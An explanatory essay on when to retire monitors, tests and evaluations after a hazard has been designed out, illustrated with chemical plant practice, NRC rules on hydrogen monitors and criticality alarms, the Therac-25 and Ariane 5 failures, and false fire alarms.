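# Retiring monitoring and evaluation once a hazard has been designed out of a system

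## What designing a hazard out means, and why monitoring then comes into question

Engineers design a hazard out of a system by changing the system so that safety no longer depends on a device or a person acting in time. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of explosive gas, a fast-spinning blade or, in an AI model, the ability to help someone build a weapon. Before the change, people usually monitored the hazard with alarms, inspections, medical checks or trial runs. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether to keep monitoring. This decision comes up in nuclear plants, hospitals, aviation and software, and lately at companies that develop AI. Operators who stop too early may miss a hazard that was there all along, but never stopping means paying for instruments when there is nothing left to detect, and sometimes the testing itself causes trouble.

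### Four ways of managing a risk

Chemical engineers commonly sort safety measures into four categories, which Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates with lawn mowers and chemical processes.

| Category | How it works | Cutting grass | Handling chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Removes the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable | A string trimmer has no blade | Water-based paint has no flammable solvent |
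| Passive | Holds the hazard back just by being there, with no sensor or moving part | The mower's deck keeps feet away from the blade | A vessel built for 200 psi contains a runaway reaction that can reach 120 psi |
| Active | Detects an unsafe state and acts on it | The blade disengages when the operator lets go of the handle | A high-level switch shuts the feed valve before a tank overflows |
| Procedural | Relies on people following rules | The operator wears steel-toed shoes | The operator cuts off the feeds if a reactor passes 75°C |

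The table lists the four categories in their usual order of reliability, from most to least. Most systems need several of them because they have several hazards. Alarms are active measures and inspection rounds are procedural ones, so most monitoring falls in the bottom half of the table. Designing a hazard out, as in the top row, removes the reason for much of the protection in the rows below.

People are likely to make mistakes when distinguishing inherent from passive safety. Hendershot, writing again in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2012), calls a safety feature inherent if nobody can defeat it without changing the process. He concedes that people disagree about cases such as the strong reactor vessel in the table, but says the label hardly matters if the design is good. That may be right for a designer, but the label matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to stop inspecting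 the vessel, because steel corrodes and a stronger vessel does not lower the pressure inside it.

### Kletz's case for avoiding hazards

The argument for working in the top row is mostly Trevor Kletz's. Kletz was a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI when, in 1974, a plant at Flixborough in England leaked hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and exploded. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he blamed the scale of the disaster on the quantity of hazardous material in the plant, which he attributed to an inefficient process. Each pass through the reactor converted only a little of the raw material, so the rest had to go through again and again. A more efficient reaction would have reduced the amount of liquid the plant needed, which more alarms could not have done.

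Kletz put the idea into the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Seven years later, toxic methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz points out that keeping stocks of such chemicals was convenient for companies but not essential. He objects to added-on protection because it can fail or go missing, and using a material that does not burn avoids both problems. A water spray, by contrast, needs someone or something to turn it on, and even then the valves may stick. Fire insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back.

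He did not want to ban large stocks of dangerous chemicals, and he warned that inherently safer designs do not guarantee complete safety. In one of his smaller examples, a tank for a non-flammable liquid is made of translucent plastic, so the operator can see the level. The plant may then need no level indicator, and nobody has to rely on an instrument that might be faulty.

Mansfield and Cassidy, in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, extend the point to whole plants. Reporting on a project for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, they argue that a smaller hazard reduces the need for safety systems, instruments and supervision, and that in the extreme case a plant may not need many of these controls. The manager of an existing plant would still have to determine whether it has reached that extreme, which is a separate and harder question.

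### The terms, in one small plant

An imaginary bottling works rinses its bottles in chlorinated water and has to remove the chlorine before the water runs into a trout stream. For years it has done this with sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas kept in steel cylinders in a shed. A gas detector hangs on the shed wall, and a fitter checks the pipe joints for leaks every month. The detector and the monthly check are both harm monitors, meaning instruments, inspections or tests used to detect the hazard or its effects. Once a year a nurse also tests the breathing of everyone who works in the shed and compares the results with earlier years. Repeated checking of people, equipment or sites over time is called surveillance.

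Then the owners replace the gas with a tank of dissolved vitamin C, which also removes chlorine and is harmless to breathe, and return the cylinders to the supplier. The leak the detector was meant to catch can no longer happen, but the gas could be reintroduced. A new manager might switch back because the gas is cheaper, or a driver might deliver the wrong drum. So a storeman reads the label on every delivery and checks once a year that the old gas line is still cut and capped. These are design checks, which confirm that the feature that removed the hazard is still in place, whereas the detector monitored for the hazard itself.

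Before start-up, a chemist mixed samples of the new liquid with every other chemical on the site, under a fume hood, to find out whether any mixture gave off something toxic. This is the plant's nearest equivalent to an evaluation, which in AI safety means a test of a model for a dangerous capability or behaviour, run before or after release. The chemist tried to provoke a dangerous reaction in safe conditions instead of waiting for one to happen.

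Residual risk is the risk that remains after the design change. Here it includes a slippery floor, a forgotten cylinder behind the shed, a mixture the chemist did not think of, and trout dying if the dosing pump stops.

Real substitutions seldom remove a hazard so completely. Water treatment plants often replace chlorine gas with bleach. According to an article on existing plants in CEP (2023), this lowers the risk at the waterworks but may increase the amount of chlorine at the factory that makes the bleach.

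### What it costs to keep a monitor

The owners of the bottling works could leave the old detector on the wall at little expense. Monitoring a bigger site or a city is expensive, and some of the costs are documented.

False alarms are the easiest to count. In 2023/24, London Fire Brigade received 52,000 calls from automatic fire alarms, almost 40 per cent of all its callouts, and less than 1 per cent of the calls from commercial alarms were for fires. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* reports that the false alarms cost around £7 million and took up 20,000 hours of staff time, which firefighters could have spent on checking buildings and giving advice. London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) says that in October 2024 crews stopped attending daytime automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings unless a person also reports a fire. Fire had not been designed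 out of those buildings, and the Brigade did not ask anyone to remove the alarms. Keeping a monitor but changing the response to it is an option that is easy to overlook when the choice seems to be between keeping the monitor and scrapping it.

Useless alarms also distract operators from useful ones. In July 1994, lightning upset the process at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and for several hours operators received an alarm every two or three seconds. Several of them missed liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled and led to an explosion. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excess of alarms among the causes. Nothing suggests that those alarms were for hazards that had already been removed, so the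 case is evidence about excess alarms in general, not obsolete ones in particular. Still, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes the principle that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response. An alarm for a removed hazard fails that standard unless someone has deliberately kept it to detect the hazard's return and has decided how to respond.

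Taking a measurement can itself be dangerous. *Reports of Worker Fatalities during Manual Tank Gauging and Sampling* (King, Esswein and colleagues, 2015) identified nine American oil and gas workers who died between 2010 and 2014 in connection with measuring or sampling tanks by hand. When a worker opens the hatch, pressure inside the tank can force out a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour. A gas monitor on one of the men who died had recorded an explosive concentration of vapour and less than half the normal oxygen. These men were measuring tank contents for production rather than safety, but a safety inspector who opens the same hatch faces the same exposure. The paper's first recommendation was to read the tanks remotely.

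The best numbers come from nuclear power, where tests of safety equipment sometimes shut down the reactor. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) identified 96 of the 383 unplanned shutdowns, or trips, at US reactors from January 2007 to July 2012 that a better system or process might have prevented. Maintenance or testing triggered 45 of them. That is about 12 per cent of all 383 trips, which is a fairer base than the 96 because the researchers were partly looking for such cases. Sixteen of the 96 trips came from the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, and 15 of those happened while someone was testing or maintaining it.

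A typical protection system trips the reactor when two of its four channels signal trouble. To test one channel, technicians often set it to "trip", and a single stray signal in any of the other three will then trip the reactor. This happened in 2009 at Braidwood 2 in Illinois, when a momentary spike reached one channel while another was under test. Investigators found no human error or broken part, and attributed the event to the way the system handles testing.

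Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, worked out when such a test is worth doing. They compare the risk that the test detects, R_D, with the risk that it causes, R_C, and call the test effective only if R_D is the larger. For equipment that fails at a constant rate λ, with a time T between tests, the detected risk is approximately

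R_D ≈ ½ λT (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core while the equipment is out of order, and R₀ the frequency while it works. Suppose a standby pump fails once in 100 months on average and technicians test it monthly. The chance that it has failed by the next test is about 1 per cent, and a failed pump will have been down for half a month on average, so R_D is half a per cent of the extra risk of running without the pump. On the other side, R_C adds up the trips that testing causes, the wear on the equipment, the errors in putting it back as it was, and the time it is unavailable during the test. Kim and colleagues leave two more costs out of the sum, radiation exposure and unnecessary work for the staff, and recommend weighing them separately.

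If the pump guarded only against a hazard that has since been designed out, a broken pump adds no risk, so R₁ equals R₀ and R_D is zero. R_C stays above zero as long as the plant has other hazards that a botched test can set off. The test used to make the reactor safer, but it now makes it slightly more dangerous, even though the technicians do it as well as before.

That supports dropping particular tests, but it is a poor argument for dropping tests in general. When staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the tests that reactors must carry out while running, they concluded that less testing could improve safety, reduce wear and reduce the burden on plant staff. But they also judged most of the testing important and found only a small fraction of the test intervals worth relaxing, according to the draft letter to operators that accompanies Marcus (1993), in *Associated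 Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements*. Where the hazard remains, testing less often has a drawback. NRC's *Issue 112* describes a proposal to test the trip systems of Westinghouse reactors less frequently. The staff expected fewer accidental trips, but also a trip system slightly less likely to work when needed.

### Why people hesitate

The case for retiring a monitor depends on R₁ − R₀ being zero, and people often have good reason to doubt that it is. Many changes described as inherently safer reduce a hazard without removing it. Hendershot's examples include a home refrigerator that runs on as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which is much safer than a large charge but still flammable. A change can also introduce a hazard that nobody is monitoring. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers replaced toxic and flammable gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which later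 turned out to damage the environment. Hendershot's rule is that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so anyone who proposes to retire a monitor should name the hazard that has been removed.

The monitor may also serve a purpose that nobody recorded. For example, the night watchman at the bottling works may know that the shed has lost power because the light on the gas detector is out.

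Monitoring is much easier to stop than to start again. The owners of the works could buy another detector within a week, but they could not recover the years of breathing tests they had skipped, or easily replace the fitter who knew which joints used to leak. If the hazard came back in the meantime, the first sign might be someone falling ill. The cost of keeping a monitor appears in the budget every month, while the harm from dropping the wrong one may come only once, years later, when the people who made the decision have moved on. This does not justify keeping every monitor, but it does justify some care about the order of the steps in retiring one.

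A sensible first step is to establish whether the hazard has gone or a control is only suppressing it. If it has gone, the next step is to list everything else the monitor does. Someone then has to determine how much evidence the decision needs, given how serious a mistake would be, and choose what to keep, which will often mean replacing a harm monitor with a design check. The operator withdraws the rest in stages, after specifying which readings or events would bring it back.

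## Checking whether the hazard is gone or only controlled

A monitor's records cannot prove that a hazard is gone. A gas detector may have been silent for five years because there is no gas in the building, or because a valve has so far held back plenty of it. A reviewer has to examine the system itself and work out what would happen if the valve failed, the plant were left unattended or its use changed. Designers sometimes apply the label "inherently safer" too loosely, so it is better to ask about particular failures than to rely on the label.

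### Taking away the power, the software and the staff

The reviewer can start by asking whether the harm could still happen with the plant's electricity off, its computers down and nobody on duty. US nuclear regulation contains an unusually exact version of this exercise. Used reactor fuel sits in racks in a pool of water. If too much of it came too close together, it could start a self-sustaining chain reaction, or criticality. Engineers express how near the fuel is to criticality as k-effective, the ratio of the neutrons it produces to the neutrons it loses through absorption and leakage. The reaction sustains itself at 1.0 and dies away below that. The spacing of the racks keeps k-effective down. So does boron dissolved in the water, which absorbs neutrons, but someone has to keep the boron at the right concentration.

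Plants that hold more than a small amount of fissile material normally need an alarm that detects criticality. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criticality accident requirements* lets a reactor operator do without the alarm on certain conditions. One is that an operator who relies on boron to prevent a chain reaction must show that k-effective stays at or below 0.95 with the boron and below 1.0 without it, both with 95 per cent probability at 95 per cent confidence. Losing the boron may then use up the safety margin, but it cannot start a chain reaction.

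The operator's case still depends partly on people, because another condition is a procedure that limits how many fuel assemblies staff may handle at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criticality Accident Requirements* (1997), which introduced the rule, relied on both design and administrative controls in judging an accident extremely unlikely. The Commission did not extend the option to factories that make fuel, where workers handle uranium more often and in more forms, and it told reactor operators to keep their general radiation monitors. A regulator may therefore allow a monitor to be removed when the hazard is partly designed out and partly controlled, but this is safe only if the regulator knows which part is which.

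Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made no comparable allowance for software failure when it designed the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to block it if the machine was wrongly set up. In the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to software and did not keep all the hardware protections. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors that remained after testing and counted only computer failures caused by faulty components or random disturbances. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

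Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from the effects. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time, which left one part of the machine set for X-rays and another for electrons. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault caused another patient's fatal overdose at the same clinic.

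The Therac-20 had the fault too. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the trips to the students' unorthodox ways of editing the settings, which triggered the same bug. The fault had been only a nuisance for years because the machine's interlocks kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's record of hurting nobody was therefore not evidence that the shared software was safe.

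Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause, and also criticise the quality of the software and AECL's slow response. AECL left the interlocks out of a new machine rather than removing them from a working one. The case still suggests an easy check to make before removing any protection, which is to find out how often it has acted and why. Fuses that blow three times a week are evidence that the hazard is still present. AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software.

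### Undoing the change

AECL's first remedy was much weaker. Four days after the second Tyler accident, it wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key, which operators used to go back and correct an entry, and to tape the switch contacts open. This blocked one route to the fault, but anyone with a screwdriver could have quickly undone it. The US Food and Drug Administration complained that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, so a technician who found the key missing might well have repaired it. The overdose in January 1987 came from a different bug that did not involve the key.

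Some changes are far harder to reverse. Manufacturers used to produce methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, as a step in making the insecticide carbaryl. *Achieving Inherently Safer Designs* describes a process that uses the same raw materials but runs the reactions in a different order, so methyl isocyanate never forms. To bring the chemical back, a manufacturer would have to rework the process.

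Many design changes remove a hazard only under certain conditions. A vessel's shape can prevent a nuclear chain reaction, for example, but only in the uranium that workers put in it, so the hazard can return without anyone rebuilding the plant. This happened at a small fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan. Staff had altered the operating manual without permission, which made it easier to use a vessel whose shape allowed a chain reaction. In 1999 workers brought together too much relatively highly enriched uranium and started one. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the reaction continued intermittently for 20 hours, and two of the three operators died from their radiation doses.

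A fixed feature can also wear out without anyone touching it. If a separate spent-fuel store uses solid materials to absorb neutrons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a way to verify that the materials still work. For dry storage, it accepts an analysis before use showing that they cannot degrade significantly over the life of the facility.

### Other operating states and later uses

A hazard may be absent during normal operation but present during start-up. A reviewer can base a checklist of operating states on OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US workplace regulator's rule for dangerous chemical plants. It requires written procedures for initial start-up, normal and temporary operations, normal and emergency shutdown, emergency operations, and restarting after a shutdown. Maintenance should be a separate item on the checklist, since that is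 often when people open things that are otherwise closed.

The answer can differ for the same material in different states. According to FindLaw's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety*, spent-fuel stores need a criticality alarm where operators handle fuel in the open air, but not in dry storage areas once the fuel is in its final packaging.

Later uses are harder to list because some of them do not exist yet. The reactor rule allows for one by limiting the exemption from the alarm to fresh fuel enriched to no more than 5 per cent, so an operator who later wants richer fuel has to reconsider whether the alarm is needed. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket had no similar condition requiring them to reconsider.

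Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to guidance software carried over from Ariane 4. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software converted some quantities from 64-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger value caused an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error.

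The designers had looked for operations that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within a target of 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of them was "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The reasoning held on Ariane 4, because that rocket could not build up enough horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds of flight to push the variable past the limit.

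Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and the Lions inquiry found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The source code didn't explain why they were unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of spotting the assumption. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, the standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

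The calculation served no purpose when it failed. It was part of a function that aligns the guidance platform before launch and gives meaningless results once the rocket moves. The variable that brought down the rocket, horizontal bias, indicated how precise the alignment was, so it was itself a kind of monitor. On earlier Arianes, engineers had let the function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. Lions presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

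People who want to keep old protections and people who want to remove them can both cite this case. The project relied on an assumption that was true only of the old rocket, and it kept a function that no longer served a purpose. Correcting either mistake would probably have saved the flight. The inquiry recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It also recommended that the project identify the implicit assumptions in all its flight software and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. A ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one.

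### Hazards that move or change form

A design change can permanently remove the original hazard and still leave people no safer. *Achieving Inherently Safer Designs* describes several such cases. A plant that keeps a smaller stock of a chemical may need more frequent deliveries, which raises the chance of a spill on the road. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced the chlorofluorocarbons in the earlier refrigerator example, did less damage to the ozone layer but exposed workers to cancer and fire risks. Water-based paint eliminated volatile solvents but introduced biocides.

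Substitution does not always have this drawback. After a 1912 US law, match makers replaced white phosphorus with other materials, and the disease it had caused, which destroyed workers' jaws, disappeared.

If a new hazard appears, the old monitor usually won't detect it. A solvent-vapour detector in a paint shop will not respond to a biocide, so the shop may be right to retire the detector but still need a different check. If the hazard has moved to a lorry or a supplier's factory, the people who need the monitoring may work for another company, and nobody at the first plant has a budget for it. The reviewer should therefore list the hazards present before and after the change at every site it affects.

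### What the rules require before a protective system comes out

In industries with dangerous processes, a manager usually cannot remove a safety device until someone has examined and authorised the change, under a procedure called management of change. OSHA requires the procedure to cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it will take and who must approve it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process. *Inherently Safer Principles* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends the same procedure for changes intended to remove hazards, because they can introduce new ones.

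In the bulletin's example, workers at a chemical plant drew a hot, hazardous sample from a reactor twice a day to check the product's composition, and some needed first aid. Engineers found that the results hardly varied as long as the raw materials, temperature and pressure stayed the same. They cut the sampling to once a week, with extra samples after a process upset, a change in raw material or a new catalyst. The variation was controlled but still possible, and the extra samples covered the occasions when the control might fail.

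OSHA's rule has two gaps. First, it exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Removing a detector without replacing it does not qualify, but reusing a component in a new system might. Ariane 5's guidance unit met its specification but failed because of what the specification left out. Second, the rule applies only to processes above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. If a plant reduced its stock to 9,000 pounds, this rule would not require it to go through management of change before removing its detectors, although that much gas can still explode.

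The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) deals with removal more directly in IEC 61511, its standard for instrumented safety systems in the process industry. These systems combine sensors, a logic unit and devices such as shutdown valves. IEC (2003), the first edition, has a separate clause on decommissioning them. Before work starts, the company must identify the hazards that the removal may affect and analyse its impact on functional safety, the part of the plant's safety that depends on these systems working correctly. The analysis must include:

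- an updated hazard and risk assessment, detailed enough to show which stages of the original safety work the company has to repeat
- safety during the removal itself
- the effect on neighbouring units and shared services

The company uses the results to plan what it must verify and validate again, and nobody may begin without authorisation. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) has since replaced this edition.

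The 2003 text is less helpful for noticing that a safety system has become unnecessary. A note recommends reviewing changes elsewhere in the plant to see whether they affect the demands on the system, but it calls for further study only of changes with an adverse effect. The system can therefore stay in place by default even if a change removes the demand altogether.

Emerson's *SIS 303* (2005), a training course from a company that sells safety instrumented systems, covers the common case in which a plant switches to a less hazardous additive and needs only some of its old safety functions. The course advises engineers to delete the unneeded code rather than bypass it and keep it for possible later use, because leftover code adds ways for the system to fail and complicates audits. But they first have to be sure what the code does, and if the documentation is out of date, they should stop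 planning the removal until they have audited the whole system.

### A short test for reviewers

Neither OSHA's list nor IEC's clause on decommissioning gives a criterion for deciding that a hazard is gone. The following rough test applies to physical plant and conventional software. AI models need a separate version.

1. Name the hazard, then suppose that the power, the software and the staff all fail together. Could the harm still happen?
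2. Count how often the existing protections have acted since the change. If nobody has kept count, start counting before removing anything.
3. Write down what someone would need in order to reverse the change. Would a setting, a spare part or a new instruction be enough?
4. Go through every operating state and every planned use, and find the assumption that makes each one safe. Has anyone checked it against data from that state or use?
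5. Compare the hazards before and after the change, including those at suppliers, on the road and in the waste. Is anything new on the list, or in a new place?

If the first or third answer is yes, or the protections are still acting, the hazard is controlled rather than gone, and the reviewer should treat the monitor as part of that control until someone shows otherwise. If an assumption under the fourth point is unchecked, the reviewer can't yet tell whether the hazard is gone. A new entry under the fifth point calls for a new monitor, whether or not the old one is retired.

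The bottling works that replaced its toxic gas with vitamin C does well on the first question, because a power cut cannot release gas that is no longer on the site. It does less well on the third, because bringing the gas back would take only a telephone order and a fitter to reconnect the pipe. The storeman's checks therefore have to continue.

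## Listing every purpose the monitor serves

A monitor may have other uses after its hazard is gone. At the bottling works, for example, the night watchman uses the detector's light to check whether the shed has power, and the annual breathing tests could also reveal asthma caused by the detergent in the bottle washer. Neither use is likely to appear in the paperwork that justified the monitoring, so someone has to go and look for them.

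### Making the list

Five questions should find most of the uses:

- Who sees the results, including people outside the organisation?
- What does each of them decide differently depending on the reading?
- Which written procedures mention the monitor, or permit something because it is there?
- Which laws, licences or contracts require it?
- Which other hazards would it detect?

The reviewer then decides separately for each use whether to keep the monitor as it is, downgrade it to a cheaper or less strictly tested version, replace it with another source of the same information, or remove it. The monitor can be removed entirely only when every use has either ended or been moved to another source. Until then, the most demanding remaining use determines how reliable the monitor has to be. A cheap lamp can replace the detector for the watchman, but the owners should ask a doctor about the detergent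 before they stop the breathing tests. An AI company's evaluation may also have several users.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has done this at least twice, for hydrogen monitors and for equipment that takes samples after an accident, and published its reasons both times.

### Hydrogen in a damaged reactor

Reactor fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the hot cladding reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can burn or explode inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. In 1978 the NRC adopted a rule on this hydrogen, 10 CFR 50.44. According to NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), which revised the rule, operators had to assume that up to 5 per cent of the cladding would oxidise. The NRC had taken the hydrogen from a design-basis accident, one that designers must show the plant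 can withstand, and multiplied it by five as a precaution.

The next year, about 45 per cent of the cladding oxidised in the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, nine times the assumed amount. In response, the NRC added requirements that depended on the type of containment. Mark I and Mark II containments, which are relatively small, had to be inerted, meaning filled with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. Mark III and "ice condenser" containments had to have igniters, which burn the hydrogen off before much of it collects. The igniters had to handle the hydrogen from 75 per cent of the cladding around the active fuel. The NRC expected the large, strong containments of the remaining reactors, known as large dry and sub-atmospheric, to survive a hydrogen burn.

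Many plants also had recombiners, which combine hydrogen with oxygen to make water. Operators therefore maintained some equipment for the 5 per cent accident and other equipment for much worse accidents.

### Why the NRC dropped the smaller release

Research in the 1980s and 1990s indicated that the 5 per cent release was too small to make a containment fail early and did not add to the chance of a large release of radioactivity in roughly the first 24 hours after core damage began. Hydrogen that built up later would put no more load on the containment than the NRC had already considered for the first day, and operators would have time to vent it. The NRC concluded that the 5 per cent release was not "risk-significant" and removed it from the rule.

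The recombiners were installed to handle that release, and they were of little use in anything bigger. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* explains that in the first 24 hours of a severe accident, either there would be more hydrogen than they could handle or the containment would already be inert.

The NRC mostly reassessed the risk in existing plants rather than relying on a new reactor design. The fuel still had zirconium cladding, and a severe accident could still produce a great deal of hydrogen. The study behind the rule found the smaller release unimportant "given intrinsic design capabilities or installed mitigative features", which included the nitrogen and the igniters. Someone has to maintain the nitrogen, and the igniters needed mains electricity, so in many plants the hazard was controlled rather than gone. The case is more useful as an example of how to identify what equipment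 is for.

Whether a reactor needed hydrogen recombiners also depended on where the regulator set its threshold. In June 2001, the French nuclear regulator directed Electricité de France to install passive recombiners, which need no power supply, in all its pressurised-water reactors by the end of 2007. Each plant would need about 40 to cope with a severe accident. The NRC's staff decided that American reactors with large dry containments did not need them. They attributed the disagreement to how the two regulators estimated the amount of hydrogen, treated chance ignition and judged a containment's performance.

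### What happened to each item

| Item | Decision in 2003 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recombiners and backup purge systems | Removed from the requirements | They served the smaller release and did little in a severe accident |
| Nitrogen in Mark I and II containments | Kept | Without it, burning hydrogen would probably break these containments |
| Igniters in Mark III and ice condenser containments | Kept | A severe accident would threaten these containments without them |
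| Mixing of the containment atmosphere | Kept | It prevents pockets of explosive gas |
| Hydrogen monitors | Downgraded from Category 1 to Category 3 | They show core damage and guide venting |
| Oxygen monitors in containments filled with nitrogen | Downgraded from Category 1 to Category 2 | They confirm that the atmosphere is still inert |

Vents at high points in the reactor's cooling system release trapped gas that might otherwise stop water from reaching the core. The NRC originally included these vents in its hydrogen requirements, but it moved the vent requirement to a separate rule because their main purpose was cooling. It also deleted a clause that forbade operators to use the vents if this might make conditions in the containment worse. Venting would temporarily add hydrogen to the containment, but it could prevent further damage to the core.

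The hydrogen monitors were the most disputed item. Bob Christie of Performance Technology had petitioned the NRC in 1999 to stop requiring hydrogen and oxygen monitoring. His case was reasonable for preventing an explosion, because the nitrogen is already in place before an accident and high pressure in the containment, not a hydrogen reading, starts the igniters. The NRC staff agreed that hydrogen monitors do not activate any of the main protections.

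But the staff found several other uses for the monitors. Operators need the readings to estimate how badly the core is damaged, to confirm that hydrogen has ignited as intended, and to decide whether to vent the containment. The readings can also help officials classify the emergency. Industry guidance recommended declaring a general emergency, the most serious class, when radiation monitors indicated damage to 20 per cent of the cladding, which corresponds to a hydrogen concentration of about 3 to 4 per cent. An NRC manual described hydrogen as the more accurate guide to core damage, because radioactive decay, shielding and water sprays all affect the radiation readings. The staff therefore rejected the option of dropping the monitors, and did so before calculating its costs.

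These uses did not require the old standard. The NRC puts accident instruments into three categories. Category 1 covers readings that show most directly whether a safety function is working in a design-basis accident. It requires duplicate equipment, standby power and proof that the instrument can withstand an accident and an earthquake. Category 2 has less stringent requirements and covers instruments that show the status of a system. Category 3 covers good commercial equipment used for backup and diagnosis.

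Oxygen monitors were graded one level higher than hydrogen monitors because oxygen can make the atmosphere flammable again late in an accident, as radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen over several days. One calculation found that this would take about 3.6 days, although it left out an effect that would lengthen the time. Much like a design check, the monitors show operators whether the nitrogen is still keeping the atmosphere from becoming flammable.

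A company that sold monitors objected to the lower grade. It warned that radiation could upset the calibration of commercial instruments, that airborne particles could damage them or clog their sampling lines, and that these problems would worsen with the severity of the accident. The company stood to gain from stricter standards, but its concerns were technically specific. The NRC replied that the rule still required monitors to be functional, reliable and able to measure continuously in the conditions of a severe accident. Inspectors could cite an operator who bought equipment without considering those conditions. Existing high-grade monitors also had a limited range, so a commercial model might be better suited.

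The NRC added that any loss of reliability would not matter much, because the monitors had little effect on the risk from a core melt. That argument is weaker, because an instrument that makes little difference to the calculated risk can still be the one officials rely on when deciding whether to evacuate a town.

The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommended in *Draft Final Risk-Informed Revision to 10 CFR 50.44* (2003) that the Commission approve the rule.

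### Taking the monitors out of the licence

A regulator can remove a monitor from one legal document and still require it in another. The technical specifications are the legally binding part of a US reactor licence that sets operating limits and required equipment tests. They had grown over the years as operators and regulators added requirements from many sources, so the NRC wrote criteria for what belongs there. Under 10 CFR 50.36, an operating requirement must stay in the technical specifications if it concerns any of the following:

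1. An installed instrument that detects significant abnormal deterioration of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, which is the vessel and piping that hold the cooling water, and indicates it in the control room.
2. A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the analysis of a design-basis accident or transient takes as a starting condition, where the event threatens a barrier against the release of radioactive material.
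3. Equipment that is part of the main way of limiting the effects of such an event.
4. Equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

If a requirement meets none of these criteria, the operator can move it to a document that is easier to change. NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2003) applied the criteria to the hydrogen equipment. The recombiners met none of them once the smaller release had been eliminated. The hydrogen monitors did not detect leaks from the cooling system, and they no longer had a role in a design-basis accident. For the fourth criterion, the staff relied on a study that had found that the monitors were not risk-significant.

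That study assumed that the Mark I and II containments were full of nitrogen and that the igniters worked. The NRC stated this and pointed out that both requirements would remain in the technical specifications, so the conclusion still held. If a monitor can be removed only because something else stays in place, the record should likewise name that other thing, so that anyone who later proposes removing it knows to reopen the decision.

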